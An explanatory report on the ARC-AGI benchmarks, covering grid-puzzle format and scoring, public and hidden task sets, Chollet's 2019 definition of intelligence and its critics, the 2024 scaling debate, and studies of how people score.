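# ARC-AGI: from the 2019 claim that pattern matching would fail to o3, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

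## What an ARC task is and how it is scored

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. AGI, which was added to the name later, stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in November 2019 with a long essay, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he wanted puzzles that an ordinary person could solve without practice and that an AI system could not solve by relying on patterns from its training. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but has harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a collection of small games without instructions.

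A non-profit organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, now maintains all three versions of ARC-AGI. It says that the four leading AI companies report ARC-AGI scores in the documents that accompany their new models. Much of the argument over those scores is about procedure, such as which puzzles a system attempted, how many tries it had and how much computing it used.

### The grids

A task in the first two versions is a set of paired grids, in which the same unstated rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver sees a few complete pairs, typically two to five according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, and then has to produce the output for a new input grid. A grid can have any height and width from 1 to 30 cells, though the 2019 grids were mostly small, with a median of nine rows and ten columns. Each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people see as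 colours and programs usually receive as the digits 0 to 9 in a text file.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a toy task that is small enough to work by hand:

```
            input     output
Example 1   1 0       1 1
            0 0       1 1

Example 2   0 0       4 4
            4 0       4 4

Example 3   0 0       6 6
            6 0       6 6

Test        0 0       ? ?
            0 8       ? ?
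```

Colour 0 is the background. One rule that fits all three examples is to find the one cell that is not background and fill the whole grid with its colour. In Example 1 that cell is a 1 in the top left corner, so the output is all 1s. "Fill the grid with colour 1" and "copy the top left cell everywhere" also fit Example 1, but both fail on Example 2, where the top left cell is background and the output is all 4s. The test grid has an 8 in the bottom right corner, so the answer is four 8s.

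Even in a task this small, the examples do not fully determine the rule. The coloured cell is in the left column in all three, so "paint the grid in the colour found in the left column" fits them equally well. On the test grid, where the left column is empty, that rule wrongly gives four 0s. Most people would never consider it, because the condition about the left column has no apparent purpose. The test grid also contains a colour and a position that occur in none of the examples, so a program that had only stored the examples could not look up the answer.

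Real tasks are more complex. In Chollet's 2019 examples, the solver has to complete a symmetrical pattern, remove stray cells from a picture, slide a red shape until it touches a blue one, extend a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle, or count the shapes and output the most common one. ARC-AGI-2 tasks tend to combine several such operations. In one, the solver crops the picture to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape.

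### Scoring a grid puzzle

The solver builds the answer grid and chooses its height and width. An answer counts only if every cell is right, so three 8s and a 0 would earn no credit in the toy task above. Most tasks have one test grid. Among the candidate tasks that Chollet and colleagues tried out on people for ARC-AGI-2, 68% had one and 29% had two. Where a task has two or three, Chollet's 2019 rule requires all of them to be right. A system's score is the share of tasks it solves.

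Chollet listed this all-or-nothing scoring among the weaknesses of his test because it lacks granularity. Some contest teams track the percentage of correct cells to gauge their progress, but that figure can mislead. Many tasks leave most of the input unchanged, so a solver could get a high percentage by copying the input, without knowing the rule.

Chollet's original rules gave three tries for each test grid, and the only feedback after a try was whether it was right. He thought three tries would allow for a slightly ambiguous task or a slip in filling in the cells. The later contests give two tries, and ARC Prize (2025) said in announcing ARC-AGI-2 that the same limit applies to people and AI. All else equal, the 2019 rule is therefore a little more generous than the current one.

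### What a solver may take for granted

No puzzle is free of assumptions, so Chollet wrote his down. He drew them from Core Knowledge, a framework in developmental psychology, which holds that people share a few elementary notions that nobody has to teach them. His list for ARC has four parts:

- Objects. Cells that touch or share a colour form a thing. Things persist when noise or another thing partly covers them, and they can affect one another on contact.
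- Goals. A solver can read some input and output grids as the start and end of a purposeful process. Chollet thought this notion useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- Numbers. The solver can count, compare, sort by size, add and subtract, with quantities up to about ten.
- Geometry and topology. This covers lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, shifting, enlarging and shrinking, inside and outside, connecting points and copying.

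ARC tasks contain no language, pictures of real objects or facts about the world, because comparing a person with a machine is unfair if one starts with knowledge that the other lacks. ARC-AGI-3 keeps this principle but changes which knowledge the tasks may assume. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) adds intuitive physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and bans digits, letters and conventions like green for "go".

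Chollet conceded that the nature of innate human knowledge is an open problem and that ARC may not capture it well.

### Public tasks and hidden tasks

The 2019 corpus has 1,000 unique tasks. Chollet put 400 of them into a training set, which developers can use to learn the format and build the Core Knowledge notions into a program. The other 600 form the evaluation set. He published 400 of these and kept 200 private.

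Chollet kept some tasks private because a developer could solve a published task and write the solution into the program. The score would then reflect the developer's intelligence, not the program's. Chollet wanted to measure how a system handles tasks that neither it nor its developer has seen before. There is now a second reason to keep tasks private, because language models train on huge quantities of web text, which may already include any published task and its solution.

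Companies such as OpenAI run their commercial models on their own computers, so outside testers have to send them the puzzles over the internet, after which the puzzles are no longer strictly secret. In mid-2024 the organisers therefore introduced a separate semi-private set for these tests. ARC-AGI-1 has 100 private and 100 semi-private tasks, according to Chollet and colleagues. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 tasks each. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

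The semi-private and private sets are also used under different conditions. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires every company whose model it tests to agree to retain none of the semi-private data, but it acknowledges that some could still leak over time. The private set is for the yearly contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. In the 2025 contest, each entry ran without internet access on four graphics processors and had twelve hours for 240 tasks, so models available only through a company's interface could not enter. Contest scores and commercial models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 therefore come from different hidden tasks and usually from very different amounts of computing.

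Keeping tasks private does not protect them forever, either. All four ARC-AGI-1 contests from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals almost nothing, but thousands of them let teams adjust their programs to those particular tasks.

The public and hidden sets are not always equally hard. On ARC-AGI-1 the public evaluation tasks are easier, so public scores overstate a system's ability. For ARC-AGI-2 the designers balanced the sets until average human accuracy on them differed by no more than one percentage point. The foundation contradicts itself on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the ARC Prize testing policy calls the public games harder than the semi-private ones. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that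 the foundation reports top results only on hidden tasks to limit the effect of leaks and of tuning to known puzzles.

### The ARC Prize Foundation

Chollet ran the first contest on Kaggle in 2020, and Lab42, a Swiss non-profit, ran two more with him in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop set up ARC Prize, at first a contest with more than a million dollars in prizes, which they funded themselves. In January 2025 it announced that it was becoming a non-profit foundation, with Greg Kamradt, who had helped lead the 2024 contest, as president (ARC Prize, 2025).

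The foundation publishes the tasks and the testing software, runs the yearly contest, and tests commercial models for a leaderboard of verified scores. It also hosts a community leaderboard, whose entries it does not normally check. For verified scores, it selects widely used models, runs each test once for no more than $10,000, and often repeats it at several reasoning settings. On the two grid versions, the model receives the task and returns an answer grid. By default, it cannot search the web or run code.

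Some of the foundation's money comes from AI companies, including companies whose models it may test. Its policy gives sponsors no privileged access to hidden tasks and no say over what it tests or when it publishes. A panel of three academics reviews its methods, but not individual results. Anyone can rerun the public tasks, but only a small group can rerun the hidden ones, so accepting the scores that matter most requires some trust in the foundation.

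### Four terms for the systems under test

Most of the systems in this report are large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict text. Four terms recur in discussions of their performance on ARC.

In writing about ARC, a base model is a language model that answers directly, without a long reasoning phase. The term usually includes finished chat assistants, though elsewhere in the field it often means a model that has had only its first round of training.

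Pretraining scaling means raising performance by using larger models, more data and more computing power in that first round of training. Chollet and colleagues estimate that developers scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first prominent examples, and *ARC-AGI-3* credits them with first demonstrating the approach on ARC-AGI-1.

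Test-time compute is the computing a system uses on a problem after training, for instance to produce a longer chain of reasoning or to make many attempts at the same puzzle. Using more of it raises the cost per task, so the foundation's leaderboard plots each score against that cost.

### The three versions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the paired grids with games. The player sees a single coloured grid, takes an action, sees what changes, and has to discover how the game works and what its goal is. The score compares the number of actions taken with a human baseline. The foundation released six games as a preview in July 2025, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers outside the foundation. The foundation launched the full set in March 2026.

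| Version | Date | Format | What its designers built it to test | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Grid puzzles, up to 30 × 30 cells, ten colours | Inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, where memorised patterns are no help | Chollet at first; now the ARC Prize Foundation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Same format, generally with larger grids and more objects | Rules that combine several steps, depend on context or use symbols defined within the task | ARC Prize Foundation |
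| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid, sixteen colours, no instructions | Exploring an unfamiliar environment, working out its goal, and planning | ARC Prize Foundation |

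## The 2019 argument that pattern matching would fail

Chollet made the grid puzzles to accompany an argument about how to measure machine intelligence, and his claim that existing AI methods would fail on them rests on that argument. He made the claim in 2019 with several reservations, but by 2024 he and ARC Prize were making a broader claim with fewer reservations.

### Why skill is the wrong thing to measure

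AI researchers have usually judged a system by its skill at a particular task, often a game. Chollet thought this taught them little about intelligence, and his main example was chess. In 1973 the psychologist and computing pioneer Allen Newell listed the abilities that people use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a strong chess program would need them too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without them, and what its makers had learned carried over only to similar board games.

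In people, we can infer intelligence from skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using an ability that would have served for other skills too. A program can reach the same level without that ability, and Chollet describes two ways a developer can "buy" skill for it. The developer can write the solution into the program, a risk that led Chollet to keep some ARC tasks private, or supply more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with the right response to each and treats any new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data it could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

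Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of 2019, large neural networks that learn from examples, were "conceptually similar" to this lookup table. He pointed to OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It had trained on 45,000 years of play and beaten top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

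AI researchers have long complained that critics stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chollet replied that this complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product, and that the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the people who wrote it.

Chollet wanted to measure generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. It comes in degrees. An image classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs shows local generalisation when it sorts new photographs of them. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalisation, because it would have to cope with things its makers had not foreseen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task, and Chollet credited it only to humans and possibly some other animals. He designed ARC to test for broad generalisation, and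 thought machine learning had so far achieved only the local kind.

Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly, but he argued that reaching a high level of skill with unlimited data would not be enough to show this.

### The definition as a formula

Chollet defines intelligence in terms of skill, priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what a system knows before it starts on a task, and experience is what it takes in while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations it later faces differ from those it practised on. An intelligent system gains skill at tasks of high generalisation difficulty from few priors and little experience.

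The formal version separates skill from intelligence, which people usually treat as the same thing. A system practises on a task and writes a program for it, which Chollet calls a skill program. The program then faces new situations without further help from the system. On an ARC puzzle, the system would be whatever studies the example grids and writes the rule as code. The finished code has skill, but under the formula only the system that wrote it has intelligence.

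To put numbers on knowledge, Chollet used algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a piece of data, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when t is already available, so it is small if t contains most of what s needs. With that notation, and in slightly simplified form, the intelligence of a system is

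```
I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]
```

- The average runs over a chosen set of tasks, the scope. Chollet thought that no system could be good at every conceivable problem, so a measure of intelligence needs a scope, and he chose tasks that matter to people.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task.
- ω is the value that the person doing the measuring places on solving it. A task of no human relevance gets zero.
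- C is a curriculum, one particular course of practice. The sum covers only those courses after which the system reaches θ, each weighted by its probability Pr(C). A system that succeeds half the time therefore gets half the credit.
- P stands for priors. It is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains at the start, or (H(Sol) − H(Sol | start)) / H(Sol).
- E stands for experience. It adds up the relevant information in each practice step that is still new to the system, and divides the total by H(Sol).
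- GD is generalisation difficulty, H(Sol | TrainSol, start) / H(Sol). TrainSol is the shortest program that handles every practice situation perfectly. Chollet's wording makes GD the share of the solution that TrainSol and the starting system explain, but the formula gives the share that they leave unexplained.

The shortest program that fits the practice data can still fail on new data. Chollet gives an example with two points on a line, −0.75 labeled False and 0.15 labeled True. The rule "True if x is above zero" is very short and fits both, but it gets a third point wrong, −0.1, which is labeled True. A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because it keeps information that wasn't needed to fit the practice data.

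A toy comparison of two systems, A and B, shows how the parts work together. Both face a single task whose shortest adequate solution is 100 bits long. In this example, ω × θ is 1 and practice always succeeds. Each system starts with 20 of those bits, so P is 0.2 for both. The shortest program fitting the practice examples, combined with those 20 bits, would still leave 40 bits missing, so GD is 0.4.

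System A learns the 80 bits it needs the first time it sees them, so E is 0.8 and its score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. System B has to go over the same examples many times, and whatever it has not yet learned counts again as new information on each pass. If this comes to 380 bits, E is 3.8 and the score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.1. The two systems end up with the same skill, but A is four times as intelligent on this task.

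Now suppose B's developer writes 95 of the 100 bits into it beforehand. B learns the other 5 bits immediately, so P + E is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, the same as for A. But GD can be at most 0.05, because only 5 bits were missing, so the score is also at most 0.05. B gets the lowest score of all even though it needs hardly any practice, because it had almost nothing left to work out.

The mathematics has a serious weakness because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Chollet noted that switching languages changes this length by no more than a constant, but the logician Gurevich showed in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that the constant can still drastically change a ratio such as GD. If the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator 100, GD is 0.01. In a language where every description is a million bits longer, GD is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, so the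 same task goes from nearly the lowest possible difficulty to nearly the highest. Gurevich accepts that one could agree on a single language with as little built-in knowledge as possible, but no algorithm can calculate these lengths in general or even approximate them to within a fixed margin.

Gurevich did not think this invalidated the definition. He liked the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency, but he doubted that it covers everything people mean by intelligence and saw the formalism more as inspiration than as a foundation. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom he consulted, asked which real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use and had not claimed that his was the "one true" definition. He expected researchers to work with computable approximations.

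### From the definition to the puzzles

An ARC score doesn't include estimates of the priors (P), experience (E) or generalization difficulty (GD) in Chollet's formula for intelligence. Instead, he designed the test to hold P and E roughly equal for everyone. His Core Knowledge list was meant to keep priors similar. He gave each task only a few examples, 3.3 on average, so that nobody could make up for slow learning with extra practice. He made most tasks by hand because, if a single program had generated them all, a developer could have solved them all by working out that program.

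ARC's control on priors depends on what kind of system takes the test. Chollet wrote in 2019 that AI systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". A language model trained on much of the web is such a system. If it fails ARC despite this advantage, the result is still informative, but success is harder to interpret because the extra knowledge may have helped.

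Chollet wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, ARC did not "appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique", explicitly including deep learning. His reasons were that the test demands broad generalisation from a few examples and that no evaluation task appears in the training set. In the conclusions at the end of the paper, he wrote without hedging that ARC "cannot be meaningfully approached" by current techniques. Both statements concern the techniques of 2019, and the paper contains no prediction about larger language models.

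Chollet suggested that program synthesis might work, meaning the automatic writing of programs that satisfy a specification, in this case a set of example grids. A developer would first build a small programming language out of the Core Knowledge notions. The solver would use it to generate many candidate programs for a task, keep those that turn every example input into its output, rank them by simplicity or likelihood, and submit the answers of the best three.

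Chollet also wrote that a human-level ARC solver would let people program AI by demonstration to do a wide range of tasks that normally need human-like intelligence. His evidence was an analogy with human intelligence tests, which resemble ARC and predict how well people do on other mental tasks.

Chollet gave his strongest caveat about this last claim. "Our claims are highly speculative and may well prove fully incorrect," he wrote, comparing them to Newell's hopes for chess. He thought they would be especially likely to fail if ARC turned out to have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts". In a section on weaknesses, he admitted that he had not measured how much generalisation the tasks require or established the test's validity, meaning that nobody had checked whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else. Because ARC had only 1,000 tasks, some overlapping in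 concept, he thought shortcuts were a real possibility and planned public contests to find them.

### How the claim hardened

The first of those contests took place in 2020, around when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. Chollet recalled four years later that GPT-3 scored zero on the public puzzles. He concluded from the contest that ARC had no obvious shortcut. Scaling then became the central issue in the field. ARC Prize (2024) described the dominant public view from 2022 to summer 2024 as a belief that language models would reach AGI through more data and parameters. A claim about the techniques of 2019 now had to become a claim about scaling to stay relevant to what the large companies were building.

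Chollet discussed scaling at length in a June 2024 podcast interview, Patel's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said he had been telling people for many years that scaling up deep learning would keep bringing gains but would not lead to AGI. He described a language model as a large memory that stores patterns and short procedures and can blend similar ones. Making it bigger adds to its skill, he argued, but "you are not increasing the intelligence of the system one bit". He thought that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but generalised no better.

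He distinguished two meanings of reasoning. One is finding a stored procedure that fits the problem and filling in the new values, and the other is assembling a new procedure on the spot when no stored one fits. He said language models do the first and are very poor at the second. His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. By his account, models managed shifts of three or five, which are common in examples on the web, but failed at nine, though the procedure is the same. He did not say which models he meant or how he had tested them, and an older model's failure would not show that a larger one must fail too.

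Chollet described a neural network as a smooth curve fitted to data, which can only generalise locally. He argued that going further requires searching through possible programs. This search can find a rule from one or two examples, but it is very slow because the number of candidates grows very quickly. He wanted to combine the two by using a neural network to guide the program search.

In the same conversation he conceded that language models generalise to some degree, because they have to compress what they store. He doubted that a language model would score 80% on ARC within a year, but added, "Maybe it could happen." Asked whether such a score would mean AI was on track for AGI, he said "Quite possibly, yes," provided the developers had not trained the model on material designed to anticipate the test. He also expected any winning solver to use parts of deep learning, and of language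 models in particular.

ARC Prize (2024) announced its contest on the day of the interview, in stronger terms. It wrote that "more scale will not enable LLMs [large language models] to learn new skills." It called ARC-AGI "easy for humans and impossible for modern AI", although it also reported a best score of 34%. It described the test, which Chollet had called a work in progress in 2019, as the only evaluation that measures general intelligence. It conceded that its claims about language models might seem extraordinary and would need strong evidence.

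Later statements varied in confidence. In September 2024, ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) presented the need for new ideas as a hypothesis, with more than a million dollars on offer to anyone who could "prove it wrong". A magazine headline, Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, was unqualified. According to a forum post, *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet argued in a talk that when language models improve in their weak areas, the cause is often laborious and brittle patching by human annotators.

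### Four separate claims

By mid-2024 four different claims were in circulation, and people often treated them as one.

- The techniques of 2019. No machine learning technique that existed when Chollet published the test can solve it. This is the claim he made in the paper, and the contests with such techniques bear on it.
- Pretraining scaling. Larger base models with more training data will not solve ARC, however far developers take them. This is what Chollet argued in the interview and ARC Prize wrote at its launch. The relevant evidence is how successive base models score when they answer directly.
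- Language models as components. No system built on a language model will solve ARC. A reader could easily get this from "impossible for modern AI" or from the Freethink headline, but Chollet said nearly the opposite in the interview.
- General ability. A system that solves ARC would have something like human general intelligence. Chollet proposed a version of this in 2019 and labelled it speculative. In 2024 he said that a solver would probably not be AGI in itself, though it would be "a huge milestone" on the way.

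A result can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. If a large language model retrained itself briefly on each puzzle and then scored 90%, that would refute the claim about language models as components. It would be weak evidence against the claim about pretraining scaling, because the system would have learned during the test. The score alone could not settle the claim about general ability either, which also depends on how the system reached its answers and how it performs on other tasks.

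### The objections of 2024

Most of the objections came up in the interview, where Patel, the podcast's host, presented the case of researchers who expected scaling to work.

He first suggested that the test might measure visual priors, in which case models trained on images would soon do much better. People inherit a visual system that evolved to pick out shapes and movement, whereas a language model receives an ARC grid as a string of digits, and most people would struggle with the puzzles in that form too. Chollet called this an empirical question and doubted it. He said the grids are easy to turn into text because they are small and have only ten symbols. Language models trained on some of the tasks also handle slight variations of them well, so he concluded that the obstacle is novelty. That evidence shows that models can read the format and apply a rule they have already learned. It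 only partly answers the objection, because an unfamiliar symmetry may be harder to notice in rows of digits than in a coloured picture.

Patel also questioned whether the knowledge the test assumes is elementary. People may find it obvious that a line bounces off a wall because they have played arcade games, and scores on similar visual tests have risen over the generations. Chollet counted bouncing as Core Knowledge, but he conceded that most Core Knowledge comes from experience in the first three or four years of life, whereas in 2019 he had described the test's priors as close to innate. This complicates the comparison with machines, because a child's early years are also a long period of training, though on very different material from a model's.

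The objection that developers can generate training data concerns a requirement Chollet set himself in 2019, that a good test should avoid tasks for which developers can produce new data at will. By 2024 developers were producing such data for ARC, and the best contest entry had trained on millions of artificial ARC-like tasks. Chollet agreed that this could defeat the test. A developer could write hundreds of thousands of tasks, use a program to turn them into hundreds of millions, and rely on some of them resembling the hidden ones. "With enough scale, you can always cheat," he said. He accepted a modest amount of training in the basic notions but saw no need for tens of millions of tasks to teach them.

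Chollet had a fair point that producing more examples of a known rule differs from anticipating an unknown one. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) provides programs that generate new examples for all 400 public training tasks, but anyone can look up the rules of those tasks. How much practice on generated examples helps with hidden tasks has to be tested by experiment.

Another argument was that the models were too small. They had fewer than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while the human brain has perhaps 10 to 30 trillion connections. Patel asked why ARC should differ from other tests, on which scores had stayed low through several generations of models and then shot up. Chollet answered that those tests reward stored knowledge and methods, so a model that stored more was bound to score higher, and that ARC had by then remained unsolved for more than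 four years. That record was decent evidence in 2024, though it could not rule out a later jump in scores.

Patel's best counterexample was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers after receiving a grammar book and dictionary for it. This looks like a new skill learned on the spot. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template somewhere in its training data, and added that if models could really learn this way, they would do well on ARC. This reply is close to circular, because it uses failure on ARC to discount success elsewhere, without any direct evidence about what Gemini had done. It also meant that a high ARC score would be unusually awkward for him to explain away. He had said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting to a task that was truly new relative to its training data.

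A narrower disagreement, over how hard it would be to add reasoning to language models, mattered most for what came next. Patel's friends in the field who were most optimistic about these models already accepted that scaling pretraining would not be enough. They expected to add slower, more deliberate reasoning by rewarding a model for chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and thought this would be fairly straightforward and take a couple of years. Chollet replied that it was "the very hard and unobvious part", and that scaling up the memory was the easy part. OpenAI announced o3 six months later, and Chollet described its method as a search over programs guided by deep learning, which was close to the hybrid he had been recommending.

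## How people score

ARC-AGI rests partly on the claim that people find its tasks easy, but in 2019 Chollet had little evidence for this. He gave the tasks to three people with high IQs, who did not communicate with each other, and at least one of them solved each task. This showed that the tasks were feasible, but not that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation set without training, as he also claimed. He hoped to gather enough human data to study the question properly.

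*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and that between them they solved every task. Chollet and colleagues later wrote that very intelligent people could get more than 97% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks right with little effort, so these two scores are a poor guide to how other people would score.

### Ordinary people on ARC-AGI-1

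*Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) was the first study with a larger group. It recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person attempted ten tasks, had three tries at each, and was told after each try whether it was right. On average, 83.8% of those who attempted a task solved it. People took about three minutes per task, and the most common score was ten out of ten.

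The tasks were fairly easy, though. Johnson and colleagues drew all 40 from the training set and left out any with a large output grid or more than one test grid. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 57.5% of those 40 tasks, but only about 21% of the contest's hidden tasks.

The 85% threshold probably comes from the 83.8% figure. In 2024 ARC Prize offered its grand prize to the first team to reach 85% on the private tasks, and it kept the threshold for ARC-AGI-2. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) wasn't sure why ARC Prize had chosen that number. She connected it with the 2021 study and quoted ARC Prize's explanation that 85% was "high enough to consider ARC-AGI as solved" but low enough to allow for imperfections in the test. She also warned that the 2021 figure was probably too high for the harder evaluation tasks.

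In September 2024, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues) reported results from 1,729 people on all 800 public tasks. Each person received five random tasks, so ten to twelve people attempted each one. They had three tries at each task and no time limit, and were paid $10 with a possible $1 bonus.

| Tries allowed | Average, training tasks | Average, evaluation tasks | Evaluation tasks that at least one person solved |
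|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The averages are uncertain because many people left early, including 242 of the 946 who worked on evaluation tasks. The three-try average would be 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved them all, though LeGris and colleagues thought both extremes unrealistic. Individual results also varied widely, with about a third of people solving every evaluation task they tried and a sixth solving none. Some may not have been trying very hard, since about 9% of the wrong answers on evaluation tasks were copies of a grid already on the screen.

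LeGris and colleagues therefore separated performance from competence. The average measures how an online worker typically does at that rate of pay, while the last column of the table is closer to what people are capable of. Ten of the 800 tasks went unsolved, but only about ten people attempted each one, which is too few to show that the tasks are impossible.

The choice between the two figures greatly affects any comparison with AI. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model solved 42% of the evaluation tasks in two tries. LeGris and colleagues counted 225 tasks that people solved and the program did not, a gap of 56 percentage points, but this compares one program with about ten people per task. The program was only 18 points behind the average person.

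### ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and colleagues listed the lack of consistent human data as a fault of ARC-AGI-1, so they ran their own tests for ARC-AGI-2, mostly in San Diego. ARC Prize describes the participants as members of the general public. Up to 34 people at a time worked alone at computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The data cover 407 people and 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, 62% of which succeeded.

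Chollet and colleagues used these results to choose the tasks. About nine or ten people attempted each of 1,417 candidates, and the team kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within two tries. Solving one of a task's test grids was enough to count, so in this respect the rule was looser than the one for AI systems. As a further check, two outside testers completed every task in the three evaluation sets.

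Participants' results had no clear relationship with any characteristic they reported, such as occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. It is at least evidence that people don't need technical training to do them.

ARC-AGI-2 has three published human averages. ARC Prize (2025) gave 60% in its launch announcement, which is for the semi-private set with two tries, according to a note under the table. Two months later, Chollet and colleagues reported that 75% of the people who attempted a test grid in the final collection solved it, and that the average person solved 66% of the tasks they tried. These later figures are probably higher because they include the public training set, where the designers put the tasks that most people solved easily. The 60% figure is the best of the three to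 compare with a model's score on hidden tasks.

The launch table also gives an average human score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 beside AI scores from two tries, but that is the three-try figure from LeGris and colleagues. Their two-try figure is 60.2%. For a panel of "at least 2 humans", the table gives 98%. This matches both the 97.8% of evaluation tasks that at least one online participant solved in two tries and the score of one of the two early testers, but neither is a two-person result.

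With two tries, people averaged 60.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. This fits ARC Prize's claim that ARC-AGI-2 keeps "the same relative ease for humans", but the groups were very different. The ARC-AGI-1 group were online workers who earned about the same whether or not they solved a task, while the ARC-AGI-2 group worked in a supervised room and earned $5 for each success. The same people would probably find ARC-AGI-2 harder. Chollet and colleagues wrote that people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly, whereas every ARC-AGI-2 task takes some deliberate thought.

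It is unclear how much longer people take on ARC-AGI-2 tasks than on ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, but the published measurements don't support a tenfold rise. Chollet and colleagues reported an average of 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds) on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1, online participants in the 2024 study by LeGris and colleagues took over four minutes per try on training tasks and over six and a half on evaluation tasks. Much of that time went into filling in the grid. When the researchers counted only pauses of five seconds or more, as a rough measure of thinking time, they got 66 seconds for training tasks and 97 for evaluation tasks. The studies used different software and participants, so their times aren't directly comparable, but the 30 and 300 seconds are rough estimates at best.

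ARC Prize put the cost of a human solver at $17 per task. Much of this was attendance fees, which ARC Prize set high enough to get people to turn up, though only 70% of those who registered did. It thought the true minimum was probably $2 to $5 per task but reported what it had spent. A few months earlier, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet gave a cost of roughly $5 per task for ARC-AGI-1. The online workers in the 2024 study cost about $2 per task. Whether a model appears cheaper than a person can therefore depend on how the researchers recruited people.

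### ARC-AGI-3

For a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize collected data from people who played on its website. It did not use this data for scoring because it could not be sure that a logged-in player's first recorded game was their first. It moved the testing to a centre in San Francisco, where it ran small sessions several times a week so that designers could quickly revise games that had gone badly.

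The testers were again members of the public. Chollet wrote on the forum Hacker News that a large fraction of them were unemployed or under-employed. Testers received $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished. Nobody told them the rules or the aim of a game. After 20 minutes on a game, the staff prompted them to wrap up, and after 30 minutes they had to stop. They could restart a level but could play each game only once.

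*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 people, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 people and doesn't explain the difference. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, with a median of 8.1 for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones, so most people who failed gave up long before the time limit.

The payment scheme may have encouraged this, because a tester who wants as many $5 bonuses as possible in 90 minutes has good reason to abandon a hard game and try the next. The foundation saw some people rushing through games this way, concluded that they had misunderstood the incentive, and excluded their sessions. It also did not count plays of 30 actions or fewer as attempts. These exclusions probably raise the measured human results, while the incentive to move on lowers them. The ARC-AGI-2 sessions had the same kind of bonus, so the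 60% average may also understate what people could do if they had more reason to persist.

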